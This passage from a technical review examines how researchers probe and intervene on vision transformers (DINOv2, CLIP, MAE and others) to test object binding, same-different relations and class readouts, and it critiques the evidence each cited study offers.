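| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Class labels (ViT-Large) | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
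| CLIP (ViT-Large) | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE (ViT-Large) | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

Li and colleagues published these figures at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Another version of the paper assigns the last three rows differently, with 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the network trained on labels. But its appendix describes MAE as close to the baseline, which agrees with the published table.

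The researchers' explanations changed along with the labels. In the version where MAE did well, they argued that rebuilding a hidden patch forces a network to infer which object the patch belongs to, while class labels reward only recognizing the main object. In the published version, they argued that class labels provide useful signals about object identity. Since they could explain either order after the fact, their explanations are weak evidence about why pretraining matters.

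The comparison may also favour DINOv2, which processed each photograph whole. CLIP takes smaller inputs, so Li and colleagues cut the photographs into pieces of 224 by 224 pixels and ran CLIP on each piece separately, with no attention between pieces. The baseline stayed at 72.6%, which suggests that the probe still compared patches from across the whole photograph, including pairs that CLIP had never processed together.

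MAE's result is weak. Its best probe was slightly less accurate than a rule with a single learned threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings, which was right 77.16% of the time. Li and colleagues also tried scoring pairs by cosine similarity, by dot product and by the next layer's query-key match, and the quadratic probe beat all three. However, the printed formulas have a minus sign in front of the similarity, so the most similar patches would get the lowest scores. If the code does the same, these baselines were too easy to beat.

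### Two identical cars

To see what the probe distinguishes in each layer, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as those on the cars and the boat's red hull. In the middle layers it picked out individual objects. In the late layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object.

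A simpler picture, with two identical cars and a boat, shows the same trade-off. Before layer 12, the probe separated the two cars but grouped patches of the same car with low confidence. As that confidence rose, the probe also began to merge the two cars. So the layer with the highest overall accuracy, layer 18, may not be the best for separating identical objects, which are rare in ordinary photographs.

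Identical patches differ only in position, so the merging may reflect a loss of positional information. Li and colleagues found that patch coordinates became much harder to recover with a linear probe at layer 21, and suggest that late layers discard position once it is no longer needed.

They also subtracted the tokens of matching patches on four identical cars. The differences fell into three separate clusters, one for each car compared with the first. They interpreted these clusters as a compact code for object identity, but the cars stood in different places, so a code for position alone could produce the same clusters.

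### Shuffling the signal

Li and colleagues then tested whether disrupting the signal makes segmentation worse. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they used the probe's matrix to separate out a "binding" part of each patch token and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They then trained new linear classifiers on the altered activations for semantic segmentation, which labels each region by class, and instance segmentation, which also separates individual objects. The segmentation scores are the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area the two cover together.

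| Share shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

When they instead replaced each patch's binding part with the average for its true object, instance segmentation improved to 37.02, but semantic segmentation fell to 43.59.

The segmentation scores measure what a newly trained classifier can read from the altered tokens, so they are not evidence that DINOv2 itself uses the signal. The training loss, which rose by 9%, is more relevant because it measures how well the network does what it was trained for. But shuffling any part of the tokens among patches might raise the loss. Shuffling a random part of the same size would show whether the binding directions matter more than others.

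Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on downstream tasks, that they tested only segmentation downstream, and that they assume a token splits cleanly into features and binding. Their claim that the signal "actively guides attention" rests partly on correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 between the probe's scores and attention weights in the middle layers, which account for at most 4% of the variance.

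### How the signal fades with distance

Most pairs of patches from one object lie near each other, so linking neighbours can already give a probe a good score. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how much the probe depends on this. Singal trained probes on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, then examined only pairs from the same object and sorted them by distance and object size. These are the probabilities of "same" for DINOv3-Large at layer 6 on ADE20K, with distances and sizes in patches:

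| Distance between the patches | Objects of 8–16 patches | Objects of 64 patches or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.50 |

The correct answer is "same" in every cell, but the probability falls steadily with distance, in much the same way for small and large objects. Accuracy on same-object pairs still dropped from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more, because larger objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart.

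Singal fitted the decline with

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance between the patches. The first term is a local signal that shrinks to 37% of its starting size over a distance of λ, and c is a floor that does not depend on distance. On a second dataset of outlined photographs, COCO, DINOv3 had a λ of about 5.5 patches and a floor of about 0.43, and the curve explained 97% of the variation. CLIP had a λ of about 7.6 and a floor of about 0.42. In MAE there was almost no signal to fit, with an AUC of only 54%.

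The decline appeared in both DINOv2 and DINOv3 with three kinds of probe: the full quadratic probe, a small neural network, and a probe that Singal calls linear but that works on products of the tokens' numbers, like Li and colleagues' diagonal probe. The size of the decline varied heavily with the probe, from 0.19 to 0.44 for DINOv3, so λ and c depend on both the probe and the network.

Singal argues that the floor reflects object class. When two patches came from different objects, the probe was less accurate if the objects belonged to the same class, by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 points in DINOv3. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching pairs on distance, and it was about twice as large as the gap from cosine similarity alone. It also tended to be larger in layers with a higher floor, but Singal tested only four layers per network and calls this pattern illustrative.

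The class effect is well supported, but its connection to the floor is less certain. Because the probe was trained on balanced pairs, it would give every pair a probability of about 0.5 if it had no useful information. A floor of 0.43 is therefore informative only when compared with the probability for equally distant patches from different objects, which the fitted curve leaves out. The class gap on COCO was also largest for small objects, at 27.8 points compared with 10.5 overall, but a class signal that does not depend on distance should remain strong on large objects too.

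Singal's other tests support the probe. It grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with a mug, as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug. Once Singal matched objects for size, the probe did no worse on partly hidden ones than on fully visible ones.

### Do continuous outlines drive the signal?

Neighbouring patches might be linked because they are close, because they look alike, or because an outline runs from one into the next. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested the effect of outlines with drawings of two identical blobs placed 5 to 12 pixels apart. They trained a quadratic probe to tell whether two patches came from the same blob. Then they tested it on new intact drawings and on drawings whose outlines they had broken by either rotating each patch or shuffling the patches within a blob. Chance accuracy is about 50%.

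| Network | Intact blobs | Broken outlines |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Class labels (16-pixel patches) | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| CLIP (16-pixel patches) | 91.3% | 81.3% |

Breaking the outlines lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points in the seven networks tested, and by 9 to 17 points when the drawings showed open curves. Continuity therefore seems to contribute, but most of the accuracy above chance remains without it. Training the probe only on intact drawings may also have caused some of the drop.

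The researchers found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attended more strongly from one patch to the next when the outline continued between them. They then replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads before the probed layer with their average values. Every network had at least one layer where this reduced the probe's performance more on intact drawings than on broken ones, and the effect was often more selective than for random sets of heads. Tartaglini and Lepori describe the result as positive but somewhat preliminary. It shows that these heads help produce the information the probe uses, but not how much they matter in photographs, where colour and texture also separate objects.

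### Same distance, same category

The best way to rule out proximity is to test "same" and "different" pairs at equal distances. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of dots on COCO photographs. They asked 72 students whether the two dots were on the same object, and trained a small neural network to answer from the last layer's tokens at the two positions. The students were right 90% of the time. DINOv3 reached 91.9%, DINOv2 89.0% and MAE 80.7%, while two ViTs trained on class labels reached 72.2% and 70.6%. Distance can't explain these scores, but class might in some cases, because dots on different objects could also be on different categories of object.

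Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, removed both cues. All their pairs came from objects of a single category in the same image, such as two zebras, and "same" and "different" pairs were equally common at every distance and direction. This balancing was necessary because proximity alone otherwise gave an AUC of 79% on COCO.

They trained no probe. They used 102 photographs to find the best layer and attention head for each network and tested these choices on 101 others, with the following AUCs in percent:

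| Network (ViT-Base) | Similarity of patch tokens | Query-key match | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 56.3 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| DINOv3 | 60.5 | 78.2 | 81.0 |
| MAE | 62.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 62.7 | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| Class labels | 59.6 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

The query-key match is itself a quadratic comparison of two patch tokens, using a matrix the ViT learned during pretraining. Its success shows that the tokens contain information about individual objects and that the network's attention uses it. Plain similarity mostly misses this information.

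Sabri and colleagues also pasted two identical zebras into a photograph. At layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2 and DINOv3, the selected heads directed the patches of each copy to a different region. Li and colleagues' probe had merged identical cars in late layers, but queries and keys are computed from the tokens, so the tokens in these smaller networks must still have contained information that distinguishes the copies. A probe trained on ordinary photographs may give that information too little weight.

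Without any training on object outlines, several ViTs learn to separate individual objects beyond what distance and category can explain. The claim that object binding emerges therefore holds for relations between patches. The evidence doesn't support the stronger idea that every patch of an object carries a common identity that any other patch can match. Such an identity should not fade across a large object, and it should separate two objects of the same class as reliably as two of different classes. The 90.2% figure is also a poor measure of how well DINOv2 separates individual objects, because it includes many pairs that a probe could classify from distance or class alone.

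It is less clear which pretraining methods produce this ability. MAE scored close to the baseline in Li and colleagues' test and close to chance in Singal's, but it beat the label-trained ViTs in Adeli and colleagues' test and had the highest attention score in Sabri and colleagues' comparison. The two weak results come from ViT-Large and the strong ones from ViT-Base, and the studies also differed in how images were prepared and tokens were read. Until someone runs the same matched test on both sizes, MAE's low probe scores are not good evidence that rebuilding hidden patches fails to teach a network about objects.

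## Intervention experiments: does the model use what a probe finds?

The most detailed test of whether a ViT uses what a probe finds concerns the relation "same or different". In CLIP, a linear probe could read this relation from layer 6 of 12 onwards, but changing the model's encoding of it reliably altered the model's answer only at layer 6. High probe accuracy in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model still uses the information there.

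*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the activation. The model might use one of those directions or none, so probe accuracy can't show whether the model uses what a probe finds. Researchers can test whether the model needs a direction by removing it, as Elazar and colleagues did in language models. They can also replace the direction's value with one from a different input to test whether that change is enough to produce a different answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that removal methods are imperfect, which makes any change in the model's behaviour harder to interpret.

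### Two tasks with simple shapes

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, fine-tuned ViTs on two tasks. In the first, an image shows two small shapes on a white background, and the correct answer is "same" if they match in both shape and colour. In the second, relational match-to-sample, there are two pairs of shapes, and the question is whether both pairs have the same relation:

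| Pair in the top left corner | Other pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red star, red star | Blue cross, blue cross | Same |
| Red star, blue star | Green cross, brown circle | Same |
| Red star, red star | Green cross, brown circle | Different |

The natural way to solve the second task is to judge each pair and then compare the two judgments. This gives researchers an intermediate step to look for.

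With 16 shapes and 16 colours, there were 256 possible objects. The researchers added random noise to the colours so that a network could not succeed by comparing single pixels. They also aligned the objects with the patch grid, so that each object fitted inside one patch if the patches were 32 pixels wide, and inside exactly four if they were smaller. They therefore knew which tokens to change to change an object.

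After fine-tuning on 6,400 images per task, the ViT-Base versions of CLIP and DINOv2 scored over 99% on new images in the first task and about 98% in the second.

### From within objects to between objects

For each attention head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went outside that object. In the fine-tuned CLIP, most heads in layers 0 to 5, the first six of twelve, linked patches of the same object. Most heads in the later layers linked an object's patches to other parts of the image.

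Attention within objects peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the first task and layer 5 in the second. In the second task, attention between the two pairs peaked after that. One would expect a network to solve the problem in this order. After layer 6, nearly all the attention from object patches to other patches went to the background, which suggests that the network stores intermediate results in background tokens.

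Lepori and colleagues call these phases the perceptual and relational stages. They also changed the activations, because attention weights show only where information could flow.

### Swapping a colour between two images

Suppose an image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, which the model correctly calls "different". If the orange cross's tokens contain its colour as a separate part, and the model uses that part, replacing it with "brown" should change the answer to "same". Lepori and colleagues looked for such a part with distributed alignment search, a method for finding the subspace (a set of directions) that carries a given property. At a chosen layer, it works as follows:

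1. Run the image and a second "source" image, which contains a brown object, through the network up to that layer.
2. Multiply the tokens of the orange cross and of the brown source object by a learned rotation matrix R. This re-expresses each token in new coordinates, some of which may correspond to colour.
3. In the coordinates that a learned mask m selects, replace the orange cross's values with those of the source object.
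4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.

As a formula, with m holding a 1 for each selected coordinate and a 0 for every other,

h_new = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ⊙ Rh + m ⊙ Rh_source]

Training adjusts R and m so that the frozen ViT produces the predicted answer, with a penalty for selecting many coordinates. The researchers trained separate swaps for colour and shape at each layer, then tested them on new images.

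In this example, they chose a source image whose correct answer is also "different", so copying that answer across could not produce "same". For objects that covered four patches, they shuffled the source object's patches during training, so a swap could work only if every patch contained the object's colour or shape.

In CLIP, swaps of both colour and shape worked in the early layers on both tasks, so the network held the two properties in separate parts of the token and used them to produce its answer. From layer 5 onwards, swaps did no better than chance. As a control, the researchers took the colour or shape from the wrong object in the source image. These swaps also did no better than chance, so the successful ones must have transferred a property of one particular object rather than something shared across the image.

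Lepori and colleagues also put the same invented vector into the colour or shape subspace of both objects. If the comparison were fully abstract, the two objects should always count as having the same colour or shape, whatever the vector. The intervention worked best with the sum of two real colour or shape vectors and less well with their average. It seldom worked when they sampled each number separately from the range found in real objects, and never with random vectors. CLIP's comparison therefore extends beyond the objects it was trained on, but not to arbitrary vectors.

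### Adding the probe's direction

For the second task, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to read from a pair's tokens whether its two objects matched. The probe has one row of weights for "same" and one for "different", and each row is also a direction in the residual stream. To change the judgment on a matching pair, they added the "different" direction to its tokens:

h_new = h + d_different

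If both pairs match, the correct answer is "same". If the added direction makes the model treat one pair as a mismatch, the answer should change to "different". As a control, they added the direction that already applied, such as "same" for a matching pair.

| | Layer 5 | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe | Near its ceiling | Stays high |
| Adding the opposite direction | Reliably flips the judgment | Success drops sharply |
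| Adding the direction that already applies | Little effect | Little effect |

At layer 5, the probe had found something the model used. The same two directions worked for pairs with different shapes and colours, so the network had a fairly general representation of "same" and "different". The control makes it unlikely that just any addition to the tokens would have flipped the answer, although adding random directions of the same length would have been a stricter test.

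The probe may stay accurate in later layers because the residual stream keeps what layer 5 wrote into the object tokens. By then, attention may already have copied the judgment to other tokens, so changing the object tokens comes too late. A probe at layer 10 could therefore be reading information the model no longer uses. The probe's accuracy curve alone gives no reason to prefer layer 5 to layer 10.

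A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The researchers added the probe's direction without rescaling it, so if token vectors are longer in later layers, the same addition changes them proportionally less. They report trying half and double strength only for two other networks, DINO and the one pretrained on class labels. CLIP might also use the information in its late layers along a direction the probe didn't find. However, attention between the objects of a pair also peaked at layer 5, which supports the view that the network makes the comparison there.

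### Which pretrained networks show the pattern

Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis on other ViT-Base networks. The last column gives accuracy on new images in the second task.

| Pretraining | Images in pretraining | Two attention stages | Adding the probe's direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | Yes | Works at layer 5 | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Yes, less cleanly | Works very well | 98.2% |
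| Class labels | 14.2 million | Loosely | Works much less well | 89.3% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | No | Works much less well | 87.7% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | No | Works much less well | 93.4% |

The researchers suggest that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the objective. The table is consistent with that but can't establish it, because the networks differ in both data and objective. MAE did better than the network pretrained on labels, although it had no clear stages and its probe directions had much less effect. A ViT can evidently learn the task well in some other way.

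A network whose attention shows two stages can also fail on unfamiliar images. The researchers tested the networks from the first task, without further training, on realistic renderings of objects on a table. CLIP scored 93.9%, but DINOv2 scored 48.0%, about chance, even though its attention still showed two stages on these images.

### Training the stages into a network

Lepori and colleagues also tried to produce the two stages through training. They trained ViTs from scratch on only 32 of the 256 shape-colour combinations, with two optional loss terms. A disentanglement loss rewarded keeping shape in one part of each token at layer 3 and colour in the rest. A pipeline loss rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7, and, for the second task, between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

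| Added loss | First task | Second task | Second task, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Disentanglement | 94.6% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Pipeline | 93.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss alone was enough for the first task, but the second needed both, which together gave 94.1% (91.4% in the paper's appendix). The whole pipeline loss was not necessary, though, since the disentanglement loss plus only the reward for attention between the objects of a pair gave 85.6%.

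These results show that a ViT can fail at the second task either because it lacks good object representations or because it doesn't compare them properly. They don't show that a pretrained network needs the same two stages, and MAE's 93.4% suggests it may not.

### Is the subspace search too powerful?

Distributed alignment search trains its subspace to change the model's answer, so it might do this through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen.

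In a toy network of this kind, an input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The network multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. In normal use, only the third value affects the output, because the first has a weight of zero and the second is always zero.

Now run the network on x = 1 and use x = 5 as the source. Along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the swap gives

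h_new = h + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh)v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The new output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if v had carried the input. But the swap produced this output by using the difference in the first value, which the output ignores, to switch on the second value, which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in the feedforward networks of GPT-2, a language model. Such directions can exist there because a feedforward network's second matrix discards many directions. In a ViT-Base, that matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and Lepori and colleagues answer the criticism by noting that they searched in the residual stream.

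Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, reject the criticism more broadly in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the proposed test for illusions would reject even the third value in the toy network, which does carry the input. They also argue that the GPT-2 experiments found no relevant structure to begin with, because swaps in the feedforward networks produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time.

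Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the search can use any non-linear map instead of a rotation, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, such maps succeeded 100% of the time even on language models with random weights. Linear maps, which Lepori and colleagues use, avoid this problem.

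The criticism therefore does not overturn Lepori and colleagues' main results. Their search failed from layer 5 onwards, so it was not powerful enough to force the predicted answer at every layer. Running it on an untrained ViT would show how much it can achieve by fitting alone. The objection applies less to the "same" and "different" directions, because they come from a probe that was trained to identify the relation and was not rewarded for changing the model's answer.

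The simple images and the fine-tuning are more serious limits. Fine-tuning taught these networks to compare objects, so the experiments don't show that CLIP does so without it. In photographs, objects overlap, vary in size and cover many patches, which makes it much harder to know which tokens to change.

### Class information in early CLS tokens

Probes can read some class information from CLS tokens in early layers, although Raghu and colleagues found that these layers change the tokens little. *Lab Note*, an informal blog post from January 2026, tests whether later layers use that information.

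The author trained linear probes on the CLS tokens at each layer of five pretrained ViTs, using ImageNet photographs. In a separate test, the author shuffled the CLS tokens within batches of 128 images at one layer and let the network continue. Nearly every image then had another image's CLS token but kept its own patch tokens.

Probe accuracy rose gradually with depth in all five networks, but shuffling CLS tokens between photographs did not lower the networks' accuracy until the last layers. A CLS token from the wrong photograph should cause errors in a network that relies on it, so these networks seem to get the class almost entirely from the patch tokens, whose information reaches the CLS token late. The post's conclusion that the early information is "never actually used" is slightly too strong, because shuffling could change the class scores without changing which class scores highest.

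Some of the networks classify from other tokens as well as the CLS token, which could hide the effect of shuffling. The author so repeated the test on DINOv2 and on DeiT, a ViT trained on class labels with help from a convolutional network, using only the CLS token for the final classification. Shuffling at the last layer then reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. The CLIP result is uninformative because the tested version classified from the average of the patch tokens instead of the CLS token, which CLIP's standard image embedding uses.

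### Counting with and without readable counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar pattern in a ViT-Base fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles. They replaced whole tokens with tokens from another image and, in a separate analysis, trained linear probes to read the count.

| Token | Probe accuracy for the count | Does replacing the token change the answer? |
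|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Low but rising | Yes |
| Object, last layers | Over 90% | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Over 90% | No |
| CLS, last layers | Over 90% | Yes |

The result in the first row is surprising. One image showed a square and a rectangle, and another showed only the square. When the researchers copied the square's token from a middle layer of the first image into the second, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. The square was identical in both images, so its token must have contained information about the rest of the scene. That information was not a precise count, because in a test with four objects, copying their tokens into an image that showed only one object never made the model answer 4.

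A layer where a probe does poorly can therefore still matter to the output. But the probe chose among ten counts from a single token and was trained on only about 750 images, so a better probe might have found more. Replacing a token changes everything in it, so the test is less specific than adding a probe's direction.

### Depth, and the danger of testing the probe on itself

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained linear probes to predict depth from the patch tokens of a ViT-Base pretrained on class labels. Removing the probe's direction raised the depth error by 49% to 165%, while removing random directions usually changed it very little. But these are errors in the probe's predictions, not in the ViT's own output, and such a probe computes

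depth = wᵀh + b

Removing the direction w from h makes wᵀh equal to zero, so the probe predicts the same depth, b, for every patch. This almost guarantees a large error, whether or not the ViT uses depth. Sanghavi acknowledges that the test shows only that the probe depends on the direction, and that a causal claim would require measuring how the removal affects classification.

Sanghavi also replaced the depth component at one layer with its value from another image and measured the effect with separate depth probes at later layers. A change at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later and 18% at layer 12, while a change at layer 1 kept only 12% after one layer. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. The effect might also shrink because each layer's probe uses a different direction, so a change could pass through the residual stream intact and still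 affect the next probe less.

### Interventions in vision-language models

In vision-language models, researchers can check how an intervention affects the model's answers. Theodoridis and colleagues found that adding their probes' directions could change the answers as expected without seeming to disrupt the models' behaviour otherwise. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) compares ways of finding concept directions in image tokens. One of them, Emb-Lens, could identify concepts well but was very poor at changing the model's answer. The paper also measures side effects by asking about unrelated properties before and after each change, which is useful because an intervention that changes many answers at once is weak evidence for a specific direction.

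In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied a task similar to Lepori and colleagues' second one. The model sees two images with the same made-up label and has to choose which of two other images should also get that label. One repeats the pattern, such as small-large-small, with new objects, while the other reuses the old objects in a different pattern. When the researchers switched off three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B, the rate at which it chose the matching pattern fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance, so the model needed those heads to answer directly. It did not need them when asked to reason in writing first, and chose the matching pattern 100% of the time with the heads still off.

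## Reading hidden states without training a probe

Because a ViT classifier's output layer is already trained, researchers can apply it to activations from earlier layers instead of training a probe. This shows which class each token would give if the network stopped there. In most ViTs trained on class labels, the method shows class information building up in the patches of the main object. But in CLIP and a few accurate classifiers, the background gets the higher scores, so a poor result doesn't mean that the information is missing.

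### The logit lens in language models

The method comes from language research, where a 2020 blog post on GPT-2 introduced it as the logit lens. Logits are the scores a model computes before the softmax. At each position in a text, GPT-2 scores all 50,257 words and word pieces in its vocabulary to predict which comes next. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output as

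logits = LN(h + F)W

where h is the residual stream after some layer, F is the sum of everything the remaining layers add, and W is the output matrix. The logit lens sets F to zero:

logits = LN(h)W

Reading hidden states without a trained probe can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so early and late layers may encode things in similar directions. In GPT-2, the early layers often give nonsense or shallow guesses, and the scores move gradually towards the final answer in later layers.

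Nothing guarantees that the directions stay the same. Belrose and colleagues found that in two other language models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the input word in more than half of the layers. Their alternative, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer:

logits = LN(Ah + b)W

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to match the model's final output rather than human labels, so the lens is less likely to learn information the model doesn't use. In language models, the lens also has far fewer parameters than a probe with a row of weights for every word. That advantage mostly disappears in a ViT-Base, where A and b would have 590,592 parameters per layer, compared with 769,000 for an ImageNet probe.

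### What changes in a ViT

A language model learns to predict a word at every position, so its output layer is suited to every token. Most ViT classifiers train their output layer only on the CLS token of the last layer. The last layer's patch tokens then have no effect on the training loss, and training does not prepare the output layer to be applied to them.

The labels available for decoding a hidden state also depend on how the model was trained. For a ViT trained to classify ImageNet images, they are limited to 1,000 object classes. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so researchers project a patch token into its shared image-text space and compare it with the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of an elephant". DINOv2 and MAE were trained without class labels or text, so researchers must first train a classifier on top of them.

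Reading the CLS token at earlier layers is easier to justify. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) does this to find the layer where the correct class first ranks highest.

### When patch tokens point to the class

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the output layer to the patch tokens of seven ViT classifiers. They scored each token by

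r = 1 − k/C

where C is the number of classes and k is how many of them score higher than the correct one. If 10 of 1,000 classes score higher, r is 0.99. A token with r = 1 identifies the class.

In the last layer, 60.7% of patch tokens identified the class in ViT-B/32, 67.0% in ViT-B/16 and 72.6% in ViT-L/16. The average score rose with depth in all seven networks. Object patches reached high scores in earlier layers than background patches, but both scored high in the deeper layers.

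The lowest rate, 52.1%, came from the one network that classifies from the average of its patch tokens. This is surprising, because its output layer is the only one trained on patch tokens. But an average can clearly indicate a class even if many of the tokens in it don't.

Vilas and colleagues tested where the class information in a patch comes from by changing what ViT-B/32 could process. The table gives the percentage of patch tokens that identified the class in the last layer.

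| Change | Tokens measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention between patches | All patches | 60.73 | 0.12 |
| Remove background patches | Object patches | 71.91 | 44.70 |
| Remove object patches | Background patches | 56.24 | 38.68 |

When patches could not attend to one another, the rate of correct class readings from their tokens fell to about that of guessing among 1,000 classes. Blocking so much attention also gives later layers very unfamiliar inputs, so general disruption may explain some of the drop. Blocking attention between the patches and the CLS token left the rate unchanged, so the patches do not get the class from the CLS token.

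The last row shows that an object's class can be read from a background patch even when the object is not in the picture. The network must have learned which backgrounds go with which classes, so a high score on a map of class scores does not always mark the object's location.

Vilas and colleagues also found that more images had at least one patch token with the correct class (95.6% in ViT-B/32) than the network classified correctly (81.7%). They conclude that misclassified images still contain correct class information. They may be right, but some of these matches could be due to chance, because each image has many patches and only one has to match.

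The same readout also works on the network's weights, without an image. Each row of a feedforward module's second matrix is a vector that the module can add to a token. For one such row in layer 11 of ViT-B/32, the highest-scoring classes are racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball.

### Do probe scores predict which patches matter?

Vilas and colleagues compared their approach with linear probes, which they trained on ten images per class for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32. The probes identified the class more accurately in some inner layers. The researchers then tested whether either method could identify which patches the network depended on.

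They ranked the patches by importance, removed them one by one, and measured the network's accuracy each time. If the ranking is good, accuracy stays high when the least important patches are removed first and falls quickly when the most important ones are. The area under the accuracy curve summarizes each test.

The ranking by Vilas and colleagues gave an area of 83.63% when the least important patches were removed first and 41.28% when the most important were removed first. An established method for finding relevant image regions did slightly better on both tests, with 84.54% and 39.29%. Vilas and colleagues' ranking let them remove up to 60% of the patches without lowering accuracy. The linear probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered.

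This is evidence that a patch can contain readable class information without being important to the decision. It is weaker evidence that reading through the output layer is better than probing, because the two rankings measured different things. The probe ranking measured how well the class could be read from each patch token. The other ranking applied the output layer to the CLS token rather than to the patch tokens, and used gradients to calculate how much the score for the correct class would improve if the CLS token attended more to each patch. A fairer test would rank patches by r, or calculate the same gradients through a trained probe.

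A simple patch score may not do well. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) scored the patches of a label-trained ViT-B/16 and found that the highest-scoring patches were mostly background, with features that correlated strongly with the CLS token. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not lower accuracy.

### Rough segmentation from a classifier

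In 2024, two researchers published a visual version of this readout as part of a software library for ViTs. They applied an ImageNet classifier's output layer to every patch token and drew the top class as an emoji on that patch. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the readout at the last layer labelled the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's as toilet. This produced a rough segmentation map, although the network had only learned to give one label per image.

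The readout was poor in the early layers. It labelled the cat's patches as a dog just before layer 9, and as a cat one layer later. Other mistakes arose because the output layer has to assign one of its 1,000 classes to every patch, even if none of them fits. It labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel, and children playing with a lion as "abaya", a kind of robe. These are a few chosen pictures without a measured segmentation score, so they show that such maps can occur but not how often.

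Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, argue that class labels are too limited to describe what a ViT represents. Training many probes would help, but someone would have to choose which features to probe for. The team instead turned hidden states into images, using a generator built to work from the output of a 48-layer CLIP network. The images began to resemble the input only around layer 30.

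This approach didn't work well for single attention heads, so they amplified one head's output and replaced the outputs of all later modules with those from a noise image. To test the resulting pictures, they pasted a flower onto photographs and switched off the heads whose pictures showed a flower. This moved the network's output back towards that of the original photograph, more than switching off random heads did. The generator can add its own details, so some of what a picture shows may not come from the hidden state.

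### Must patch tokens be decodable?

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested how often these maps highlight the object. For each image, they compared the correct class's average score on object patches with its average on background patches. They call a network "aligned" if the object scores higher in at least two thirds of images, and "inverted" if it does in less than one third.

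Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two were in between. Every CLIP-type model tested was inverted. The table gives some examples, with accuracy on the same set of images.

| Network | Object scores higher (% of images) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 | 91.2 |
| DeiT-Base | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| DINOv2-Large with a trained classifier | 63.5 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4 | 92.4 |
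| DeiT-Small | 1.4 | 90.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0 | – |

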